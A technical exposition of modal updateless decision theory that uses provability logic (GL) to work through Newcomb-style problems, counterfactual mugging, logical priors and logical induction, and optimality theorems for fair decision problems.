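The problem can be compared with a version in which someone fills the opaque box without consulting the agent's program. If the box is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. The agent tests one-boxing first, checking whether PA proves a → ¬a, which is equivalent to ¬a, and one-boxes if it does. Otherwise the agent checks ¬a → ¬a, which PA proves, and two-boxes. The equation is therefore a ↔ □¬a. Its solution, □⊥, is false, so the agent takes both boxes.

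If the box is empty, the agent first asks about two payoffs that no action can yield. These questions again reduce to whether PA proves ¬a or a, and the equation is again a ↔ □¬a, so the agent takes both boxes. Modal UDT therefore gives the causal decision theorist's answer when the box's contents do not depend on the agent's program, and FDT's answer when they do.

### Finding copies of the agent

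The graph formulation requires someone to say which parts of the world depend on the agent's decision function. Soares and Fallenstein describe how hard this would be in practice. The graph needs a single node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that runs it. Whoever draws the arrows would have to recognise the algorithm even if another agent ran a version that was written in a different programming language or deliberately scrambled. They would also have to include programs that resemble the agent without being copies of it, such as another player's imperfect model of the agent's behaviour.

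An agent that searches for proofs does not need this information in advance. The environment is itself a program that computes an outcome, and the agent tries to prove what that program returns if the agent's own program returns a certain action. If the environment contains a disguised copy of the agent, and PA can prove that the copy gives the same output, the proof about the outcome can use that fact, so identifying the copy is part of the proof.

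Slepnev makes a similar point in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Suppose someone replaces U with a program U′ in which the calls to A are no longer recognisable. If PA proves that U and U′ return the same payoff, every proof about U becomes a proof about U′, and the agent still takes one box. In GL this follows because provably equivalent formulas can replace each other anywhere, even inside □.

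Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume the graph as an input to FDT. The proofs replace it with something that follows from the text of the programs, which is the strongest point in favour of the construction. But this works only as far as PA can prove the relevant connections. If two programs always agree but PA cannot prove it, the agent may treat them as unrelated. Soares and Fallenstein add that the algorithm identifies the best policy only when there is a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome. They consider the proof version more complete than the graph version, "although still ultimately unsatisfactory".

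### How a calculation replaces the oracle

No computer could run the agent that solved Newcomb's problem above. To reach question 3, it has to establish that PA proves neither ¬a nor a, which no finite search through proofs can do. Yet a few lines of reasoning about depths 0, 1 and 2 were enough to determine what it does.

Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains the connection with a very simple universe. U returns 10 if the agent takes action a₁ and 5 otherwise. The agent asks its oracle whether PA proves "if I take a₁, U returns 10" and, if so, takes a₁. If not, it takes a₂. The argument then has four steps:

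1. Arithmetic can express "this program returns this value", even for programs that call a halting oracle.
2. By inspecting the code, PA proves that U returns 10 if and only if the agent takes a₁. It also proves that the agent takes a₁ if and only if PA proves "if the agent takes a₁, U returns 10".
3. If a stands for "the agent takes a₁" and u for "U returns 10", these facts have the form u ↔ a and a ↔ □(a → u). The solution in GL is a ↔ ⊤.
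4. Since fixed points are unique even outside GL, the other details of the agent's program make no difference. PA proves that "the agent takes a₁" is equivalent to ⊤, and so proves that the agent takes a₁.

The same method works for any loop that queries the oracle with a fixed, finite set of questions. Fallenstein's mechanical way to find the formulas is to list every possible combination of answers, run through the agent's code by hand for each, and note which action results. The formula for an action then joins the combinations that lead to it with "or". With m actions and n outcomes there are 2ᵐⁿ combinations, or 256 for Newcomb's problem with four payoffs. The short formula above gives the same result because the agent stops at the first yes.

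This does not conflict with Turing's theorem that no program can do what a halting oracle does. The oracle could answer questions about any program, but the calculation works only when PA can reduce both the universe and the agent to formulas of GL. If U filled the opaque box exactly when some unsolved conjecture about prime numbers was true, the equation would contain a letter for that conjecture, and evaluating depths would not show whether it was true. The calculation also assumes that □⊥, □□⊥ and so on are false, which PA cannot prove. Reasoning outside PA, we can therefore conclude that the Newcomb agent one-boxes, although PA does not prove it.

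Arbital's *Modal combat* describes the same arrangement for programs that play games against each other. The players have halting oracles, but anyone can quickly work out how a match will end. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a more recent tutorial, suggests an intuitive picture of the method in which the possible worlds are a data structure that tracks levels of quotation, such as reality, one player's picture of the other, and that player's picture of the first. Its author likes the approach because it makes modal logic feel like running an algorithm.

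Soares and Fallenstein consider the need for an oracle "forgivable" because they intend the algorithm as a definition of choosing the best policy, and a definition doesn't have to be runnable. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to make FDT precise, but the calculation then predicts what an ideal agent would do and leaves open how a real one should approximate it. Slepnev says that his examples carry over to programs that check proofs one at a time, but only "with some caveats".

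In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares automated the calculation by adding modal UDT to the program that Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had written for the 2014 paper on cooperation. The agent takes only a few lines of Haskell code, which loop over outcomes, loop over actions within each outcome, and test for provability. The user supplies the decision problem, the default action and a number ℓ, and the program works out what modal UDT does when it searches for proofs in PA+ℓ.

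They tried the program on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box if she can prove in PA that the agent will one-box. They thought they had already proved on a whiteboard what modal UDT does in this case, but the program found instead that the agent takes its default action. They rechecked their proof, found a mistake, and after correcting it could prove the program's answer by hand. Fallenstein had warned that they had written the code quickly and could not guarantee it was correct, so the corrected proof also served as a check on the program.

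## Observations, probability and unsettled mathematics

So far the agent has seen nothing before acting, and its choice has determined the outcome with certainty. In the 2023 online discussion *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, one participant asked whether there was a version of FDT that a computer could run. Slepnev offered his provability-logic version, which he said can also handle observations and probability, but not other agents or "any kind of logical probability". He added that it is "a bit tautological", because writing a problem in these formulas is already most of the work. Worked examples support his claim about observations and probability, and show why uncertainty about mathematics is different.

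### Choosing a policy instead of an act

A *policy* maps each observation the agent might make to an act. To handle observations, modal UDT treats each policy as a single action. The agent searches for proofs about policies as it did about actions, picks a policy, and takes the act that policy assigns to its observation.

The standard test is the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher. Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. Suppose she predicts by running the agent's program, so she is never wrong. Let f mean that the agent takes only box B if it sees box B full, and e that it takes only box B if it sees box B empty.

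| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Formula | What the agent finds | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one box | one box | f ∧ e | full | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | f ∧ ¬e | full | $1,000,000 |
| both boxes | one box | ¬f ∧ e | empty | $0 |
| both boxes | both boxes | ¬f ∧ ¬e | empty | $1,000 |

The agent gets $1,000,000 exactly when f is true. Suppose it tests the policies in the least favourable order, from the bottom row of the table to the top. At the $1,000,000 level its questions are:

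1. Does PA prove ¬f ∧ ¬e → f? This is equivalent to f ∨ e.
2. Does PA prove ¬f ∧ e → f? This is equivalent to e → f.
3. Does PA prove f ∧ ¬e → f? It always does.

At depth 0 the answer to question 1 is yes, so the agent takes both boxes whatever it sees. That makes f ∨ e false at depth 0, so at depth 1 the answer to question 1 is no. But e → f was true at depth 0, so the answer to question 2 is yes, and the agent takes both boxes if box B is full and one if it is empty. That makes e → f false at depth 1, so from depth 2 on the agent reaches question 3 and takes one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. In arithmetic, it therefore finds box B full, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000.

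An agent that compares its acts only after seeing what is in the box does worse. If the box is full, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so the agent would take both, as CDT and EDT recommend. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. The policy version never assigns $1,001,000 to two-boxing, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full box never sees one.

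Yudkowsky and Soares use Parfit's hitchhiker to answer the many people who still find it absurd to leave $1,000 behind while looking at a full box. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Many people think the agent should pay, yet the two problems have the same structure. In both, the agent receives the large benefit only if it would give up $1,000 after receiving it. In the logic, "the agent survives" is equivalent to "the agent would pay", so modal UDT pays.

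Opponents can appeal to the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows for certain what each act yields should take the act that yields most. A participant in the 2023 discussion rejected the principle because it rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice from before or after the observation. The logic cannot settle that, because it can only be used to find the best policy once the payoff of each policy is given.

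In the transparent problem, if the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full box, its payoff depends on what it would do in a situation that never arises. This causes trouble for theories in which agents learn from experience. A proponent of one such theory, infra-Bayesianism, said in the same discussion that its usual guarantees exclude this version of the problem unless the predictor sometimes errs. Modal UDT needs no such exception, because f is a sentence of arithmetic with a definite truth value whether or not the agent ever sees a full box.

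The published formula for FDT considers one act at a time. An agent that sees a full box intervenes on the variable for its function's output given "full" and leaves the output given "empty" alone. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses among policies. The two versions agree on every problem in their paper but differ in some problems with several agents. Treating policies as actions therefore brings the logical version of FDT closer to the one they prefer.

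The drawback is the number of policies, which is kⁿ for k acts and n possible observations. With two acts, 10 observations give 1,024 policies and 20 give more than a million. Using one letter per observation, like f and e above, keeps the list of letters short, but the agent still has to test every combination of their truth values.

The depth at which the agent settles also grows with the number of policies. If the list of payoffs begins with one that no policy can yield, such as $1,001,000 here, the agent first checks for each policy whether PA proves that the agent will not adopt it. As a result, it adopts a different policy at each of the first four depths and settles only at depth 4. With 1,024 policies, it would settle at depth 1,024. This growth limits what anyone can calculate, though it does not matter to an ideal agent.

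### Expected utilities as outcomes

Modal UDT needs a ranked list of outcomes, but an outcome need not be a single event. In his comment on the 2014 post by cousin_it, Demski pointed out that the outcomes can be expected values, ranked from highest to lowest. Someone must first supply a prior, which lists the ways chance might turn out and the probability of each. Formulas then specify what the agent would receive in each case. Every combination of payoffs has a weighted average, so "the expected utility is $4,950" is shorthand for a finite list of the combinations with that average, joined by "or". The averaging happens when the problem is written down, and the logic itself contains no probabilities.

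For example, the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem might be right only 99% of the time. An agent that takes one box when box B is full would then find it empty 1% of the time, so its choice when the box is empty starts to affect its expected payoff.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one box | both boxes | $990,010 |
| one box | one box | $990,000 |
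| both boxes | both boxes | $11,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $10,010 |

With a perfect predictor, two policies tied at $1,000,000, and the agent chose between them by the order of testing. The 1% error rate breaks the tie by $10, in favour of taking both boxes when box B is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT gives the same recommendation.

With expected values, the ranking also depends on how large each payoff is and how likely. A simple example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Nesov describes in the 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

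The agent acts in only one situation, so it has two policies. Paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. Let a mean that the agent pays when asked. The expected utility is $4,950 if a is true and $0 if a is false. The problem has the same form as Newcomb's problem with two listed payoffs, so the agent pays regardless of which policy it tests first. If the prize were $50, paying would be worth −$25, and the agent would refuse.

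Suppose instead that whoever writes the problem updates on the coin first. The outcomes are then a loss of $100, exactly when a is true, and $0, exactly when a is false. This gives a ↔ □¬a, the equation from the blackmail problem, and the agent refuses. So the algorithm pays or refuses depending on whether the list of outcomes describes the world before or after the toss. Modal UDT is updateless about the coin because the problem is stated with the original prior, and nothing in the algorithm prevents someone from updating that prior before stating the problem.

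A problem can also involve both observations and chance. Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, work through the absent-minded driver, a problem adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver has to continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second, but cannot remember which one he is at. He fails if he always continues or always exits. Slepnev lets the driver see a coin flip at each intersection, so a policy says what to do on heads and what to do on tails.

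Slepnev ranks the outcomes by how many of the four equally likely pairs of flips get the driver home. The agent first looks for a policy that provably succeeds in all four cases, then in exactly three, and so on. Continuing on heads and exiting on tails succeeds only when the flips are heads and then tails, and the opposite policy succeeds only when they are tails and then heads, so the agent ends up with a policy that works in one case out of four. No other way of randomising does better, since a driver who continues with probability p gets home with probability p(1 − p), which is at most ¼.

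These examples involve a handful of cases, but Demski noted that in complicated situations expected values are often intractable, even when the agent knows the exact probabilities. The agent is then uncertain about the result of a calculation, which is already a kind of mathematical uncertainty. He suggested having the agent look for proofs that if it takes some action, its expected utility is at least a certain amount. It would then take the action with the highest such *lower bound*.

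This extends the method to many more problems, but a proven minimum is different from an estimate of an action's value. Suppose one action is worth $5,000, though the agent can prove only that it is worth at least $3,000, while another is worth $4,000 and the agent can easily prove it. The agent takes the second and loses $1,000. Demski also considered an agent whose prior covers all possible programs for the universe. Such an agent would have infinitely many possible outcomes to consider, so the calculation in GL would no longer apply, and the agent would have to stop searching after a fixed time. He still thought the proposal might be unrealistic, because it used none of the existing work on logical uncertainty.

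### Replacing the coin with a digit of π

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about mathematical facts that the axioms settle but the reasoner has not yet computed. FDT's formula allows for it by assigning probabilities to mathematical facts. Modal UDT assigns no such probabilities, because it only checks whether PA proves an implication.

Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging shows the effect. Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Someone who has not calculated the digit would presumably think even and odd equally likely, so paying would again seem to be worth $4,950.

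The 10,000th digit of π is 8. Let d mean that this digit is even. The agent wins $10,000 only if ¬d ∧ a is true, but PA proves d, because the digit can be calculated. The $10,000 outcome is therefore provably impossible, leaving a loss of $100 for paying and $0 for refusing. If the agent tests paying first, the equation is again a ↔ □¬a, and the agent refuses. Slepnev's slides describe the aim as finding the correct decision "never mind the reasoning cost". For an agent with no limits on its reasoning, the digit is as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2, so there is no odd-digit case to include in an average.

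One could make the agent pay by giving each parity a weight of ½ in the list of outcomes, as though the digit were a coin, but that only solves the original problem again. Whoever sets up the problem must supply the weights, because PA does not, and must also specify what would happen if the digit were odd. Proofs cannot determine that, because PA together with the false claim that the digit is odd proves every possible payoff.

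Nesov also considers a version in which the *position* of the digit of π is random, and modal UDT pays in that version. Omega tosses a coin to choose between the 10,000th digit, which is 8, and the 10,001st, which is 5. It asks for $100 if it chose the 10,000th, and if it chose the 10,001st it pays $10,000 provided the agent would pay when asked about the 10,000th. Both parities now occur in the problem, so PA's ability to prove them does no harm, and paying has an expected value of $4,950. Modal UDT refuses in the original version because the alternative to the actual digit is a contradiction.

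### Why an updateless agent might still want to pay

Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains why it is a mistake to refuse to pay when one knows the digit is even, although refusing looks sensible. It uses the example of an AI that has to write its own successor. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the AI receives whatever the successor wins or loses. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if Omega asks. From the AI's point of view, this is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so it writes a successor that pays.

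The successor then calculates the digit, finds that it is even and has to pay anyway. A successor that followed modal UDT would refuse. But one of the main attractions of updateless theories is that agents do what they would have committed to doing, without needing to make the commitment. Modal UDT has this property for coins but not for digits. Slepnev argued that an agent would seem to need a fixed "logical prior", inherited from a creator that knew less mathematics, to have it for both. It would have to keep caring about impossible worlds even after finding them as absurd as a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

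Some commenters denied that the problem is well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had the digit been even and the agent checked it. But an agent that checks would have found the digit odd, so there may be no fact about what it would have done had the digit been even. A commenter on Nesov's post asked whether one should also pay if Omega replaces the 10,000th digit of π with the number 0, and how Omega would then work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd.

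Nesov's answer is that Omega edits the agent's program, replacing each test of whether the digit is odd with the opposite answer, and runs the result. This works for a short program with a single visible test. It is much harder for an agent that reasons in PA, since the parity of the digit follows from the axioms and there is no single line to replace. Nesov accepted that changing whether 1 is even would be far more pervasive than changing a digit of π, but he thought the same idea should apply.

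The problem has a clear answer if Omega runs the agent's unedited program on the message "the digit is even". The 10,000th digit is even, so the agent proves that paying loses $100 and refuses. The 10,001st is odd, so the agent proves that being disposed to pay on hearing the message wins $10,000, and it has that disposition. Modal UDT therefore wins when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even, which is better than always paying. If Omega edits the program instead, an agent that pays only for odd digits wins nothing in either case. The case against modal UDT therefore depends on Omega being able to evaluate the impossible alternative, and nobody in these discussions had a general definition of how it would do so.

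One commenter proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent does not pay", Omega should conclude that the agent would pay. Another commenter objected that the parity of some digits might have a very short proof, and that it would be unfair to penalise the agent for that. The proposal also cannot be expressed in GL, which does not represent the length of proofs.

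### Putting probabilities on mathematical claims

Slepnev, Paul Christiano and others tried to construct a logical prior at a MIRI workshop in September 2013. Under the standard set in Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, the agent should pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, but if offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should calculate the digit and bet accordingly.

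Fallenstein and Christiano had earlier built random theories by adding axioms one at a time. If the theory already settled a sentence, they left it alone, and otherwise they chose at random between the sentence and its negation. This method cannot produce uncertainty about a digit of π, since any theory strong enough to calculate the digit settles it. The workshop participants therefore tried excluding only theories with a *short* proof of a contradiction. They got stuck because a theory could reach a point where adding either a sentence or its negation produced such a proof.

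They next tried scoring complete theories by how many local consistency checks they passed. On this account, A counterfactually implies B if the best-scoring theory containing both A and B scores as high as the best one containing A. But PA is consistent both with the claim that it is consistent and with the denial of that claim, so PA counterfactually implies both.

Slepnev considered one version successful. It samples proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and discards the invalid ones. The probability of a payoff given an act is the share of proofs ending in that payoff, among the valid proofs that the act leads to *some* payoff. This gives usable numbers even in an inconsistent theory, so one can take a weighted average over PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd". To handle the ordinary bet, the agent chooses which program to run next, so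 it can choose one that calculates the digit first.

Slepnev reported that this algorithm meets the standard "given a suitable prior", but the agent's builder still chooses the weights on the theories. The probabilities also depend on how one writes down and samples proofs. The fixed-point theorem and the short calculations by depth no longer apply to such an agent.

Ordinary probability theory gives little help with unsettled mathematics. Suppose that every theorem of PA must have probability 1 and that, when PA proves two sentences incompatible, the probability that one of them is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Then "the 10,000th digit of π is even" has probability 1, because PA proves it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that even these probabilities, which leave no uncertainty about the digits of π, are never computable. The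 best available ones are computable *in the limit*. A program can print a series of guesses that approaches the right number, but no one can tell at any stage how close the current guess is. If the probability of "some number has this property" must also be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it, then every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1. By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment.

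A reasoner that can actually run must therefore give some theorems a probability below 1 for a while. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that does this. It treats each sentence as a share that will be worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that a probability of 50% on a given day means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a separate process keeps proving theorems. The algorithm counts as a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices.

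Several useful properties follow from this condition. One is that a logical inductor learns suitable statistics for sequences of claims that look random to it. If the digits of π look random to every fast trading strategy, the inductor will come to assign a probability of about 50% to "this digit is even" for distant digits that it has not yet calculated. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, contrasts this with agents that search for proofs, which either prove a statement within their budget or do not. A logical inductor assigns the statement a probability before it is settled, which lower bounds on expected utility did not provide. While that probability is 50%, the agent can average over both cases, and paying in counterfactual mugging can again look like a good bet.

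But the price changes once the process proves that the digit is even. An agent that always uses today's price then refuses to pay, as modal UDT does. To pay, it would have to keep using a price from some earlier day, and the condition on traders does not determine which day. Demski's post *the happy dance problem* describes the search for "logically updateless" reasoning as an attempt to repeat updateless decision theory's success with ordinary uncertainty in the case of mathematics.

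Never updating also has drawbacks, even with a physical coin. Demski gives an example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega returns a week after the first mugging and asks for another $100, explaining that it is using the same coin toss. The agent still uses its original prior of 50% for heads, so its calculation is the same and it pays again. If Omega comes back every week for a year, an agent that never updates hands over $5,200 because of a single toss that it saw land tails.

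## The case that the method is optimal

Modal UDT has obtained the best available outcome in every example so far except the problem with a digit of π. A few examples cannot show how it does in general, but in late 2014 Fallenstein and several colleagues proved theorems about whole classes of problems. They showed that no decision theory gets the best outcome in every fair problem, but that for each fair problem some version of modal UDT does.

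"Best" could mean that no other agent would have done better in the same problem, or that the same agent would not have done better by acting differently. Fallenstein writes in *Third-person counterfactuals* that people seem to care about the second sense, but that the first is easier to analyse. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran discussed this choice on the first morning of Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. They decided to compare different agents and, to their surprise, soon had the first version of the main theorem.

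### What makes a problem fair

Comparing agents is only informative if the problem treats them alike. A problem could pay $1,000,000 to every agent except those that run modal UDT, which would then lose however well they reasoned. In a *fair* problem, the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chose that action.

To express this in provability logic, let a₁, …, aₘ describe the action of one agent and b₁, …, bₘ the action of another. Write Pⱼ(a) for Pⱼ(a₁, …, aₘ), and likewise for b. The problem is **provably extensional** if GL proves

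(a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ) → (P₁(a) ↔ P₁(b)) ∧ … ∧ (Pₙ(a) ↔ Pₙ(b))

If no letter in the problem is inside a box, this formula is a tautology of propositional logic, so GL proves it. Newcomb's problem passes the test when the predictor runs the agent, because its payoff formulas are a and ¬a. The lamp and blackmail problems pass for the same reason.

A decision problem can fail the test when the agent's action appears inside a box. The formula above only assumes that the two agents' actions match, but the substitution rule in *A primer on provability logic* requires GL to *prove* that they do.

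Suppose that the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes, so that "the box is full" is □a. One agent one-boxes unconditionally, so a is ⊤. Another one-boxes exactly if PA is consistent, so a is ¬□⊥. Since PA is consistent, both take one box. If the problem were provably extensional, GL would have to prove

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥)

This simplifies to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means that if PA is consistent, it proves its own consistency. That is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so GL, which proves only truths, cannot prove it. The two agents act in the same way, but the unconditional one-boxer finds $1,000,000 and the other finds an empty box. The problem is therefore not fair in the sense the optimality theorems require, and they do not cover it.

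A fair problem amounts to a table with one outcome for each action. However, its formulas may contain boxes around sentences unrelated to the agent's action, and PA may then be unable to prove which outcome the table assigns to each action.

### A problem that defeats any given theory

The LessWrong user drnickbone argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein formalized the argument in provability logic. In the "evil" problem for a theory T, an agent gets second prize if it makes the choice T would make in that same problem, and first prize otherwise.

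Take the case of two actions and two prizes. Let T(u) be the formula for "T takes action 1", where u means that the agent wins first prize. As in every modal decision theory, u occurs in T only inside boxes. The construction has three steps:

1. Let a mean that the agent facing the problem takes action 1, and b that T would take action 1. The agent wins first prize if ¬(a ↔ b) and second prize if a ↔ b.
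2. Suppose that T is itself the agent. Both letters then describe the same choice, so b must satisfy b ↔ T(¬(b ↔ b)). On the right, b occurs only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem supplies a solution, B.
3. Replace b with B and leave a open. First prize is now ¬(a ↔ B), and second prize is a ↔ B.

When T faces the finished problem, its choice A must satisfy A ↔ T(¬(A ↔ B)). B satisfies this equation by construction, and the solution is unique, so GL proves A ↔ B. T therefore gets second prize. The problem is provably extensional, because a occurs only outside boxes. With more than two actions, the problem compares two lists of formulas instead of two single formulas. Outcomes below second prize never occur.

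For modal UDT one can calculate B. Since b ↔ b is a tautology, the equation in step 2 reduces to b ↔ T(⊥), so the agent chooses as though it could not win first prize. If it tests action 1 first, it takes action 1 if PA proves ¬b. Otherwise it takes action 2 if PA proves b. If PA proves neither, it finds that action 1 provably yields second prize, and takes that. The equation is therefore

b ↔ □¬b ∨ ¬□b

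This is the equation from Newcomb's problem with four listed payoffs, and its solution is true in arithmetic. Modal UDT takes action 1 and gets second prize, while an agent that always takes action 2 gets first prize.

In the discussion of these problems, one participant replied that the winner merely thinks for longer than the loser. In the participant's example, a CDT agent beats a UDT agent by working out what the UDT agent will do, which takes strictly more computation than the UDT agent used. The participant expected an agent with 11 years to think to beat one with 10. On this view, the CDT agent has more information but isn't wiser, because the UDT agent could do just as well if someone told it what its rival had decided.

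The reply works well against a rival that calculates B, but less well against an agent that takes action 2 without calculating anything. Still, that agent wins only because action 2 happens to be right here, and it has its own evil problem, in which action 1 wins first prize. So evil problems show that no theory wins on every problem, but they give no reason to prefer any particular rival to modal UDT.

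### How one true axiom can help

Modal agents have no time limit, so more thinking time cannot help them, but stronger axioms can. PA+φ is PA with the closed formula φ as an additional axiom. As with PA+1, GL can express "PA+φ proves ψ" as □(φ → ψ), so a version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+φ is still a modal decision theory.

A simple fair problem shows why the agent might need an additional axiom. Action 1 wins first prize if PA is consistent, and action 2 wins it if PA is inconsistent. The other action gets second prize. Since PA is consistent, the agent should take action 1. Let a mean that it does. If modal UDT searches in PA and tests action 1 first, it asks four questions:

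1. Does PA prove that action 1 wins first prize? This is a → ¬□⊥.
2. Does PA prove that action 2 wins first prize? This is ¬a → □⊥.
3. Does PA prove that action 1 gets second prize? This is a → □⊥.
4. Does PA prove that action 2 gets second prize? This is ¬a → ¬□⊥.

The agent acts on the first question that gets a yes. World-by-world evaluation gives these results:

| Depth | First question with a yes | Action taken |
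| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 and later | 4 | 2 |

In arithmetic, the agent takes action 2 and gets second prize. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the implication in question 1, and the agent would take action 1. PA proves this, and therefore proves that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and the agent gets only second prize. PA proves none of the other three implications, so the agent acts on this one.

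Let φ be ¬□⊥, the claim that PA is consistent. PA+φ immediately proves a → ¬□⊥, so the agent gets a yes to question 1, takes action 1 and wins first prize.

Fallenstein's **optimality theorem** generalises this example. For every provably extensional problem there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem. The proof has four steps:

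1. *Write down the payoff table.* For each action i, consider an agent that takes it unconditionally, which means substituting ⊤ for aᵢ and ⊥ for the other letters. Exactly one of the outcome formulas then comes out true. Call its level f(i). Let φ be the conjunction of these true formulas, one for each action.
2. *Show that no agent can beat the table.* Any agent in fact takes some action i. Because the problem is extensional, the agent gets the same outcome as one that takes action i unconditionally, which is f(i).
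3. *Show that the search finds a best action.* Let i be an action with the best possible outcome, j. Inside PA+φ, suppose that the agent takes action i. By extensionality its outcome is the same as that of the unconditional agent, and φ says that this is j. So PA+φ proves "if I take action i, the outcome is at level j".
4. *Show that an earlier proof does no harm.* The agent may find some other provable implication first and act on it. PA+φ proves only truths, so the agent really gets the outcome that this implication promises. The search runs from best to worst, so that outcome is at least as good as j.

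In the example, step 1 gives exactly ¬□⊥. In the evil problem for modal UDT in PA, it gives B itself.

The theorem has content even though φ tells the agent what every action yields. An agent that reasons about itself can know the payoff table and still choose badly, because it may find a vacuous proof about an action it does not take and rank its options by that proof. Step 4 shows that this cannot happen to modal UDT in a fair problem, because if the agent acts on a proof, it takes the action the proof is about, and the implication is then not vacuous. The theorem therefore shows that the agent uses correct information correctly, but it leaves open where the agent would get that information.

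Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had first proved a version for agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Fallenstein described that argument as more complicated.

### Doing as well as a rival

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version in which the agent needs less information. Let T be any modal decision theory, and suppose T takes action i in some provably extensional problem and gets outcome j. If φ is true and PA+φ proves both facts, then modal UDT searching in PA+φ gets an outcome at least as good as j.

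Inside PA+φ, suppose modal UDT takes action i. It then does what T does, so by extensionality it gets what T gets, which is j. PA+φ therefore proves "if I take action i, the outcome is at level j", and the search stops there or earlier. As before, stopping earlier cannot lead to a worse outcome.

This makes the reply to the evil problems precise. An agent that can prove what its rival does and gets will do at least as well as the rival, even if it does not know the payoffs of the actions the rival does not take. The theorem applies to every theory whose choice and result PA+φ can prove, so modal UDT does at least as well as the most successful of them without being told which one to imitate.

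The result also covers rivals that take one action unconditionally. If the payoff formulas contain no boxes, PA can prove what each of these rivals gets, and modal UDT needs no additional axiom. Examples include Newcomb's problem with a predictor who runs the agent and counterfactual mugging with a coin.

### Consistency axioms

In both theorems, φ depends on the problem. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a single series of axioms is enough, namely the consistency axioms that turn PA into PA+1, PA+1 into PA+2 and so on. The new axiom in PA+n is equivalent to ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ means n boxes in a row.

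The argument relies on the fact that for every closed formula, some PA+n proves either the formula or its negation. In *On GL*, a chapter of his textbook on provability logic, Boolos (2010) proves the key step, that every closed formula reduces to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. He describes this as one of the oldest results in the subject. If n is at least as large as the longest run of boxes in the combination, PA+n proves that each of these parts is false, and the truth value of the whole follows by propositional logic.

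T's action and payoff in a given problem are expressed by closed formulas, so PA+n proves both when n is large enough, and modal UDT searching in PA+n then does at least as well as T. If T is an agent that unconditionally takes the best action, this gives the optimality theorem again, with a consistency axiom in place of the payoff table. Fallenstein checked that the optimality result should also hold for agents that use an explicit chicken rule instead of searching from best to worst.

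The number of boxes in the problem gives a value of n that is large enough. Each entry in the payoff table is a closed formula, and PA+k proves every true closed formula with at most k boxes, because the truth value of such a formula settles by depth k. So if the formulas of a provably extensional problem contain k boxes in total, modal UDT searching in PA+k gets the best outcome. A smaller n may be enough.

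In *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations*, Icard and Joosten (2012) point out that in any arrangement of possible worlds for GL, the truth of a closed formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest path leading down from it. This explains why one series of consistency axioms is enough. They also show that if one substitutes only closed formulas for letters, the principles that always hold are those of finite linear orders, which they see as further evidence that consistency statements are "inherently linearly ordered". Any true closed axiom follows from a consistency axiom far enough along the series, so the agent's designer never has to choose between competing true closed axioms.

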